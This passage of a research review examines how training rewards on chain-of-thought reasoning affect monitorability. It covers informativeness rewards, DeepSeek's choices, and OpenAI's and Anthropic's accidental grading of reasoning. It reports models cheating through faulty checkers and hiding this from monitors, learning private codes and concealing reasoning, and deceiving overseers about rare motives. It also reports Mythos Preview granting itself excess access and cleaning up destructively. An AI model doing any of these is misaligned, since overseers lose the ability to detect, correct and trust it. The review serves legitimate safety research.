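An outcome reward doesn't guarantee informative reasoning, even without a penalty on the reasoning. One of Anwar and colleagues' tasks used difficult maths problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. Another asked the model to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and rewarded any statement that compiled, including empty ones. With only the outcome reward, the models learned to write plausible working and then submit the exploit, and monitor accuracy fell sharply in both tasks. The reward gave the models no reason to hide the negative-number trick, but writing a minus sign takes no planning, so they didn't need to mention it in their reasoning.

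Xiong and colleagues looked at ordinary training data and found that the effect of outcome rewards depends on what a model trains on. To measure monitorability, they inserted hints into test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. The score is

(share of influenced answers flagged) × (share of other answers cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitorability usually rose quickly in the first 300 training steps and then levelled off or fell. Training on science questions alone made a 4-billion-parameter model slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder on code.

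Data on following instructions, such as keeping to a required format or word count, helped most. These are the highest scores that the models reached at any point in training:

| Training data | 4-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Instruction following only | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| All four together | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Maths, code and science, then instruction following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

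The models in the last row trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the order of training may matter less than it appears to in the table. Instruction data alone also made the smaller model considerably worse at other tasks. Mixing data is therefore more attractive, and it needs no reward on the reasoning.

The smaller model also scored lower on average after training on hard maths problems (0.21) than after training on easy ones (0.39). Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the hard problems yielding too few rewards for the model to develop consistent habits of reasoning. That is a worry for developers who train on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where step rewards also help most.

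Some of these gains may come from models referring more closely to the prompt. In the more monitorable models, the final answer drew less on the reasoning and more on the original prompt, as measured by attention weights. A model that refers closely to its prompt will tend to mention any hint the prompt contains, which improves the score even if its answer depends little on the reasoning. A second test altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Its results agreed well with the main score for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

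### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in February 2026, rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The idea comes from information theory. If the reasoning carries I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) about whether the model cheated, beyond what a reader can learn from the prompt, then reading it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). That limit is 20 percentage points when I is 0.02, and zero when the reasoning adds no information.

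Developers can't compute I for every kind of misbehaviour, since they don't know them all in advance. The reward instead measures information about the output as a whole. For attempt i among n attempts at the same prompt, it is

rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) × [log p(yᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, cₖ))],

where |yᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term is how likely the output is after its own chain of thought. The second is how likely it is, on average, after the chains of thought from all n attempts.

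Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.25, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four chains of thought contained the same vague remarks, the program would be equally likely after each and the reward would be 0. In the BuildTool case, bland comments about checking the configuration fit an honest repair about as well as a cheat, so they should earn less than a sentence that proposes to skip the tests. A PRM would score the two the other way round, but this reward does nothing to discourage the cheating itself.

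Anwar and colleagues added this reward while also training against a CoT monitor, which would normally teach a model to hide. Their 7-billion-parameter model gradually stopped cheating on short Python problems, never started on the maths problems, and cheated less often on the Lean task but did not stop. Coverage rose on all three tasks.

| Task | Coverage, outcome reward only | With a monitor's penalty | With the penalty and the informativeness reward |
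|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Maths with a faulty checker | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean translation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

On the maths task, most of the improvement came with the monitor's penalty, even though that penalty made the monitor less accurate. Fuller working therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals the cheat.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later paper from largely the same team, applies the reward in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no task reward and no monitor. Bakker and Anwar also capped the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, and they limited how far the model's outputs, given a particular chain of thought, could drift from the original model's. This limit discourages the model from inventing a private code, because each chain of thought has to keep roughly its original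 meaning.

They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on Python problems and fool a monitor.

| Model | Cheats (%) | Solves honestly (%) | Monitor's recall (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Then rewarded for longer reasoning | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Then rewarded for informative reasoning | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

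Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Bakker and Anwar traced the extra honest solutions to a change in the model's reasoning, because its earlier version would also have written correct programs if given the new chains of thought.

The stage also partly repaired the damage from the length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA-Diamond it restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens, but on AIME it restored only 24% of the lost monitorability. In a third test, a customer-support model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. After the stage, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials that a monitor caught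 rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

### What informative reasoning costs

Bakker and Anwar report that their method preserved or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME when they applied it to the compressed model. But in the February experiments, adding the informativeness reward to a fully reliable outcome reward could lower the share of problems solved, though careful tuning removed most of the loss. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a larger loss on the maths task and needed more tuning.

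In a stress test on GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on science questions was 81.6% with the informativeness reward under a standard prompt and 91.4% with the task reward. Under two prompts that told the model how the informativeness reward worked, accuracy was 91.3% and 90.0%. The loss of accuracy is hard to quantify because it almost disappeared when the prompt changed. The test also measured gaming. With one of those two prompts, 55% of chains of thought repeated the final answer at least twice, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. This repetition barely raised the reward, because an answer that every attempt would give is just as predictable from the other chains of thought.

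The more serious weakness is that a model could learn a private code. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can decode counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. Without the informativeness reward, the model left out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and wrote out its working in full. In three runs, it hid part of its reasoning, sometimes by planting mistakes that it then ignored. In the last run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, and this run had the highest informativeness score. The model's accuracy collapsed in that run, so its code worked poorly, but a more capable model might develop a better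 one. The limit on drift in *Monitorability Is Trainable* should make such codes harder to learn, but may not prevent them.

### Which rewards a developer might allow

Rewards for correct reasoning steps have the strongest case for an exception, because they are the only one of the four common types whose main potential benefit is a more accurate model. The risk seems low on maths problems with reliable answer keys. It rises on coding and agent tasks, where the outcome check is weaker and a second signal would be most useful. A developer could use these rewards only on tasks with reliable outcome checks, but a model that learns to hide its reasoning on one kind of task can start hiding it on others, so this restriction may not contain the effects.

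There is more direct evidence that an informativeness stage helps monitoring. It adds little capability, except where it undoes cheating, so allowing it wouldn't recover much of the forgone gain. A light readability reward is probably harmless, and DeepSeek has used one for language consistency. A length penalty saves money on every answer, so developers have a strong reason to want one, but they should expect to lose some coverage and should measure how much. The case against penalising suspicious reasoning still holds wherever a model can gain from cheating.

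Any exception would also require some monitors that never influence training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Matt MacDermott's argument, which shows why. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who uses the test only to discard failures ends up with an aligned model half the time, because the models that pass include 9% of all models that are aligned and another 9% that are misaligned. If the developer trains against the test and models can easily learn to fool it, nearly every model passes and the chance of getting an aligned one stays near 10%.

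No published work has tested any of these rewards in a training run at the scale of the leading models. The largest model in the informativeness experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly answered single questions. Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that their method would take more compute for agents that take many steps, and that nobody yet knows whether its gains persist under further training or deliberate evasion.

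Scale could also change how the other rewards affect monitoring. OpenAI found in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues found in-conflict rewards hard to optimise because their models tended strongly to reason transparently. If larger models can control their reasoning more easily, the same rewards could damage monitoring sooner. The most useful missing experiment would be to train a frontier model at length with a PRM on its private reasoning, in environments with known loopholes, and compare its accuracy and detectable cheating with those of a copy trained without any reward on its reasoning.

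## What developers' own training runs show

No developer has published that comparison, but several have described how they trained their models, including rewards they tried and dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that some of their graders read chains of thought by mistake. These accounts seldom isolate the effect of a single reward. However, they cover much larger models than the controlled experiments did, and they show what developers choose when trying to build the most capable model they can.

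### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek left most of its model's reasoning ungraded for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 671-billion-parameter base model on maths, coding and logic problems to produce R1-Zero. To set the reward, a program checked each final answer or ran the submitted code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between two tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

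With these rewards, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check and correct its own work, although none of the rewards targeted this. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. The base model's training data already included a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may partly have learned when to use habits it already had.

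R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 updates with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The runs by Palandye and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues had less than a tenth as many updates. R1-Zero was still improving long after the point where those runs ended, with a jump at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt. A short experiment can therefore make outcome rewards look weaker than they are.

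Model size also mattered. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. One exception was a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 with this kind of training, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained version. The controlled experiments on step rewards used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may have been run at the sizes where outcome rewards work least well.

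DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project, and Guo and colleagues give three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because labels from models may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, they found that a model trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, as happened in the small-scale experiments, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process. They conclude that a PRM is good at ranking finished attempts, but its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computation it required.

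DeepSeek gives no scores for its attempts to use process reward models (PRMs), and it cautions that their failure doesn't prove that PRMs can't work. But DeepSeek was willing to grade reasoning for other purposes, so it had good reason to keep a PRM if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Its decision not to keep one is the best evidence from a large training run that, in early 2025, developers gave up little performance on maths and code by not rewarding a model's reasoning.

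It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because step checkers have improved a great deal since then. DeepSeek later used a trained verifier to reward written proofs, although that verifier read only the submission.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs, which developers can do without rewarding the chain of thought, made a much larger difference than any step reward in the controlled experiments. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 samples generated with R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes scored 47.0%. But the leading developers have no stronger model to generate samples with, and the smaller model may also reproduce the stronger one's undesirable behavior.

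### Where DeepSeek graded the reasoning anyway

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So when DeepSeek trained R1, it calculated the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language and added that share to the other rewards.

To measure the effect of the language reward, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, while training with it kept the language consistent, with comparable maths performance and slightly worse coding performance. They show these results as curves and give no figure for the loss in performance.

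GRPO may explain part of it. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO magnifies small differences in the language scores, as it may have done with the step scores in Palandye and colleagues' experiment. On the hardest problems, the model would then be learning only to write in one language.

This reward made the model slightly less capable, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. A developer who doesn't use the reward therefore gives up readability rather than performance, which is the opposite of the trade-off a PRM is supposed to offer.

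DeepSeek also used learned graders to train R1 to be helpful and harmless. The helpfulness grader read only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness grader on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This grader read the reasoning as well as the summary, so it would penalise harmful content in the reasoning even if the answer was fine.

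Harmful reasoning is a problem for companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads a model can read its full reasoning. A company that runs its own chatbot can show users a summary instead. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, R1 scored 58% when the evaluation left out its reasoning and 35% when it included it. Higher scores are safer, and these figures exclude DeepSeek's separate filter for risky content. R1's scores on five other safety tests hardly changed. Open-weight developers who leave reasoning ungraded may therefore expose users to more harmful text, even if their models lose no capability.

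DeepSeek used the learned graders for only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage, because training longer with them led to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness grader, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. This grader didn't read the reasoning, so the problem came from using a learned grader, not from grading the reasoning.

R1-Zero and R1 allow a rough comparison between a model whose reasoning DeepSeek never graded for content and one whose reasoning it sometimes did.

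| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school maths olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 was far better at programming and following instructions, while R1-Zero was better at science and on one of the two maths competitions. R1 also had extra fine-tuning and different training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the rewards on reasoning. It does show that a model can reach a high level in maths and science without those rewards.

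### What other open-weight developers did

Other developers of open models have made different choices, and MiniMax went furthest with M1 in 2025. It began with rewards for correct answers and the right format, then mixed in general tasks on which a reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. The reward model favoured long responses, and M1 learned to exploit this. MiniMax had to keep watching for this and recalibrating the reward model during training, which is the kind of maintenance DeepSeek had wanted to avoid.

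Alibaba's Qwen team shaped Qwen3's reasoning before reinforcement learning began. It fine-tuned the model on examples after removing those whose reasoning showed guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense. The team later trained the model on about 20 kinds of general task, but did not say whether the graders read the reasoning.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a harsh length penalty, so the model writes at most a paragraph of reasoning. This makes each answer cheaper to generate, but gives a monitor little reasoning to check.

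Filtering written examples involves no reward, but like training on selected solutions, it can still teach a model to hide things if the filter removes admissions of cheating. Qwen's filters seem to have targeted quality rather than candour, so this risk was probably smaller.

These models differ in size, data and compute as well as in their rewards, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much any model gained from having its reasoning graded. Their developers' choices are more informative. Open-weight developers mostly graded reasoning to make it shorter, more readable or more acceptable to users. They relied mainly on checking results to improve accuracy on maths and code.

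### What OpenAI and Anthropic do on purpose

OpenAI has the clearest policy against grading reasoning. In March 2026, it described an "ongoing commitment" not to put optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. In November, it called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and said it had so far relied on chains of thought as part of this.

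OpenAI's models are among the strongest in the world, so a developer can reach the frontier without grading reasoning. But this doesn't show whether, or by how much, grading would improve OpenAI's models. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 80% on a test and a model from a rival that grades reasoning scores 76%. Grading may have added nothing to the rival's score, or it may have added three points and the rival scored lower because it had less compute.

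Competition between developers provides a somewhat better argument. If grading reasoning gave a very large advantage, a developer with no policy against it would probably have used it to pull ahead. Developers who don't grade reasoning are therefore probably not giving up a huge gain, but they could be giving up a few percentage points, which differences in data and compute could easily hide.

OpenAI's policy may also have improved its models. In the frontier run that Baker and colleagues described, staff could find and fix broken training tasks because the model still wrote openly about exploiting them. A developer who had penalised such reasoning might have ended up with worse training tasks, which would have offset part of any gain from the penalty.

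Anthropic has a similar rule but relies on it less. Its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview says the company doesn't train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions, one deliberate and one accidental. In the deliberate case, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on some transcripts from earlier models, after applying filters that could read the reasoning.

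The update also describes a way to correct bad behaviour without grading the reasoning. Early internal users of Mythos Preview found that it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have, or cleaned up destructively after its work. Anthropic built new training tasks that drew out these actions and penalised them. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the work, so the model could not earn reward by doing the same thing covertly. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the tests still rewarded any cheat that the monitor missed.

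Some of the new tasks began after the bad action and trained the model to admit what had gone wrong. Anthropic developed them without checking their effect on its main safety tests, to keep those tests independent. Building such tasks takes more work than penalising whatever a monitor flags, and staff must know which behaviour to correct. But it is an example of a leading developer improving a model's conduct by rewarding its actions.

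### How graders came to read the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had read the chain of thought during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and other released models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training runs. The exposure was awkward because GPT-5.4 Thinking was also the first model for which OpenAI had promised to report how well the model could control its own reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the disclosure.

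Anthropic had made similar mistakes more than once. The largest gave reward code access to the chain of thought of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It affected three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Redwood Research also describes a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6. The older Claude Opus 4 had exposure too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether avoiding it was a priority.

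| Models | Share affected | What had access to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | Language-model graders |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of attempts | Reward code, including preference models in some cases |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate error | Under 0.01% of attempts, mostly late in training | Training feedback |

The shares are not directly comparable, because a reward computed with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily depend on it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand, so it passes the swap test. A preference model predicts which response people would like better, and its score can easily depend on the tone or content of the reasoning. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of attempts in which Anthropic's rewards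 depended on the reasoning. The 1.5% is uncertain because OpenAI's post left unclear whether the figure referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

Preventing such accidents should take little work. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward code or grader receives. If 8% of attempts are affected, the chance of finding at least one in that sample is above 99.9%. But if only 0.01% are affected, the chance is about 1%, and a developer would need to check about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding one.

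Redwood Research also proposes, in effect, running the swap test automatically on random attempts. It estimates that one person could have noticed Anthropic's error in the earlier models in a few hours and set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. So enforcing the policy adds almost nothing to the cost of training a frontier model. Enforcement is hard to organise, though, because many teams build training tasks and any of them can make the mistake.

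### What the companies' checks could detect

OpenAI used two main checks. It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

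Together, these checks make it unlikely that the accident caused a large, general loss of monitorability. If the graders had strongly favoured bland reasoning, their scores would have changed when they could no longer see the reasoning. If the model had stopped explaining itself, its monitorability score should have fallen. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models.

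The first check could easily miss a small effect. Its baseline was how often two graders that couldn't see the reasoning agreed when their prompts differed slightly. If such graders disagree on about 3% of attempts, and a grader that can see the reasoning also disagrees with one that can't on about 3%, access to the reasoning could still be changing 1% of the scores. As a more sensitive measure, Redwood Research suggests averaging each kind of grader's scores over several prompts, then comparing the remaining difference between the two kinds with the normal spread of rewards.

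A monitorability score could also stay high after training had removed a rare warning sign from a model's reasoning. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader marks down only those. The model might learn not to mention the wish while its reasoning stayed as informative as before about everything else, so the score would hardly change. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought this scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident led the models to suppress signs of this kind.

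Even then, a monitor might catch the model doing harm. The model would probably have to reason in writing to carry out a complicated plan, and the grader in this scenario never penalised such reasoning. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had dangerous goals. They might then release it, or use its output to train other models, without knowing there was anything to look for.

Anthropic's evidence is less direct. In one test, its researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and let the model continue. If the model had been hiding information in its choice of words, the paraphrase would have destroyed that information and accuracy should have fallen. Accuracy did not fall, which is good evidence against a private code in maths. The test doesn't establish that the model writes down everything relevant, because a paraphrase omits whatever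 the original omitted. It also didn't cover computer use or office work, where much of the exposure took place.

Anthropic says that it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but that it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Anthropic's safety argument for the model doesn't depend much on the chain of thought. This makes the uncertainty less of a problem, but it may also be why nobody prevented the error.

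Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Redwood Research found OpenAI's conclusion reasonable assuming the missing information supports it, but not at all convincing assuming OpenAI reported selectively. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an ICML paper, proposes four measures that developers should disclose regularly: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four, although each measure was reported by at least one.

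### Why a small share of a large run can matter

In the scenario about rare admissions, 0.1% of the affected 1.5% of attempts contain an admission, or 1.5 in every 100,000. (Redwood Research's review gives ten times this figure, which looks like an arithmetic error.) In a run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's, the grader would penalise about 80 attempts, which may be too few to change the model much. In a run with a hundred times as many attempts, it would penalise about 8,000.

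OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its runs. For illustration, Redwood Research assumes that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores in the affected attempts, then it changed the reward for up to

10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens.

R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per competition problem, so 1.5 billion tokens is equivalent to about 170,000 such solutions. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that the affected part of OpenAI's run, though a tiny share of the total, involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. It would also have involved a more capable model.

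A weak influence on the reward over many attempts can have a similar effect to a strong influence over fewer attempts. Redwood Research assumes that the number of attempts needed for the same effect rises in proportion as the influence weakens. Under this assumption, if the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else put together, training on 100 million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 attempts with a reward based on the reasoning alone. Theory predicts this for the simplest training algorithms with small updates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but developers probably know much more about whether it holds in practice.

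OpenAI deliberately graded the model's reasoning in several experiments to test the effect directly. All but one used more graded attempts than any of the affected released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for the kinds of property OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

Grading might affect rare admissions of a bad motive differently from confidence. Every chain of thought sounds confident to some degree, so a grader that scores confidence influences every attempt. A grader can penalise an admission only when one appears, which slows learning, but the model also has much less to change before the admissions disappear. It isn't obvious which effect matters more. An experiment could settle this by starting with a model that occasionally makes such admissions, applying a weak penalty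 and counting the graded attempts until they stop.

### Other pressures on the same reasoning

Training new models on the output of earlier ones may do more than the accidents to make these companies' models harder to monitor. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models this way. A new model could then inherit a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if no grader ever read that model's reasoning. This is more worrying because OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Developers also can't necessarily undo a mistake by fixing the grader, because its effects may survive in the training data for later models.

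Grading outputs can also change the reasoning indirectly, as happened in the spillover experiments. In the post about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the accidents. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its output and sometimes thinks in the output, so rewards on the output probably affect both. The written examples used to start off its reasoning may also have taught it to leave things out.

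Greenblatt also suspects that this kind of pressure mostly affects what a model writes when it doesn't need to write anything, and that it probably does less to help the model solve hard problems without written reasoning. If so, casual admissions would disappear first, and a monitor would still see the reasoning that a model needs for difficult plans.

For these reasons, Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on whether developers train on the chain of thought. A developer could avoid every reward based on the chain of thought, give up whatever performance those rewards would have added, and still end up with reasoning that is hard to monitor. Avoiding these rewards can still help, but it helps less if other parts of training also make the reasoning harder to monitor.

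### What the accidents suggest about capability

The disclosures were about monitoring, and Redwood Research's review does not report whether performance differed between models trained with and without the exposure. Any conclusion about capability is therefore inferred from how the graders behaved.

OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. If showing graders the reasoning hardly changes the rewards, it can't teach the model much that it wouldn't have learned anyway. So OpenAI probably lost almost no capability in those runs by removing the graders' access to the reasoning.

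This doesn't apply to rewards designed to use the reasoning. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning by mistake, so they presumably had no instructions to look for sound steps or partial progress. They may have ignored the reasoning because the submitted work already contained everything they needed. They also scored whole transcripts, so their scores lacked the step-by-step information that a process reward model provides.

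The affected share was also too small to show much about performance. If access changed 1% of the scores in 1.5% of attempts, it changed about one reward in 6,700. That is unlikely to raise accuracy by the one to three points that step rewards added in the controlled experiments, but it might be enough to remove a rare habit such as admitting to a bad motive. The accidents could therefore have damaged monitoring slightly without improving the models.

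Anthropic's accident involved a larger share of training, but it is no easier to interpret. The same error affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so none of the three can serve as an unaffected comparison for the others. A commenter on Redwood Research's post wondered whether Claude controls its reasoning differently in software engineering, where the error didn't occur, than in the three affected areas. One could also compare performance across these areas, but they differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to trust.

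The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant is the most promising source of evidence. OpenAI presumably has two versions of the model that differ mainly in whether graders could see the reasoning, and it has already compared their monitorability. Their scores on ordinary maths, coding and agent benchmarks would show whether letting graders see the reasoning affected the capability of a commercial model. To measure the gain developers give up, OpenAI would have to train a third version with a grader designed to reward good reasoning.

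## What ungraded reasoning is worth to a monitor in late 2026

Developers who leave reasoning ungraded may give up some performance, but they get a better chance of catching misbehaviour. The benefit is how much more a monitor catches by reading a model's reasoning along with its actions than by reading the actions alone. OpenAI found a large difference in late 2025. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and have more control over what they write, so the benefit may be shrinking even for developers who have never graded a chain of thought.

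### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They use the same kind of score as Xiong and colleagues,

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the monitor's recall, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent attempts that it clears. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25.

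The more common F1 score, which combines recall with precision, depends on how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor catches 99% of cheats and clears 99% of honest attempts, its F1 is 0.99 when half of all attempts are cheats, but 0.66 when only 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, so developers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

Scoring a monitor also requires knowing what the model did, which the researchers determined in three ways. One was outcome-property tests, in which the result shows that the model misbehaved. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have cheated.

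Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one physics problem, the model must calculate how fast a muon travels if it covers 1,000 metres in its average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each relying on named results such as the Lorentz factor. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of those ways in the model's reasoning.

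Intervention tests change the prompt and look for a change in behaviour. Suppose a model picks a certain answer to a four-choice question 25% of the time, but 85% of the time when the prompt hints at that answer. The hint must then explain at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the responses that give the hinted answer. The researchers can't tell which responses those are, so a monitor gets a perfect recall score if it flags at least 71% of all responses that give the hinted answer. This threshold can be too low. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint explains 94% of those responses, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the ones the hint explains and still get a perfect score.

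Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets, along with a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise.

### How much the reasoning adds

GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor and saw the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The reasoning alone was far more useful than the actions and answer, however long the model reasoned, and seeing everything usually worked best. Monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor had only actions or short chains of thought to read. Letting the monitor think for longer helped more when it could read the reasoning.

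There were exceptions. In one set of tasks, a tool or a piece of information was missing and the model had to admit it couldn't finish. Some models lied without mentioning the lie in their reasoning, probably because such a simple lie takes no planning. According to OpenAI, monitorability was also very low on a test of whether a model sides with users in moral disputes to please them.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, provides a check from outside the company. METR had models secretly complete a side task while doing their main one. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less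 room for improvement.

A developer can get more out of a model's reasoning by asking a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the new chain of thought. OpenAI found that this improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Giving the monitor only the model's answer to the follow-up helped less, so the reasoning contained admissions that the answer left out. Follow-up questions require no training and use extra compute only when a developer chooses to ask them.

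### Buying monitorability with inference compute

Developers can also accept the other kind of monitorability tax by running a smaller model that reasons for longer. To measure this tax, the OpenAI researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. If the large model was running at low effort, switching to a smaller one that reasoned for longer usually gave higher monitorability at the same capability.

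The compute needed to generate an answer is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count times the number of tokens it writes. For example, a 200-billion-parameter model might write 1,000 tokens per answer, while a 50-billion-parameter model needs 8,000 to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model has a quarter of the parameters but writes eight times as many tokens, so it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100% by Leike's measure.

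The developer could instead have used the extra compute to let the large model write 2,000 tokens. If that raised its accuracy from 70% to 72%, choosing the smaller model would lose those two points. OpenAI describes the loss at this fixed compute budget as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

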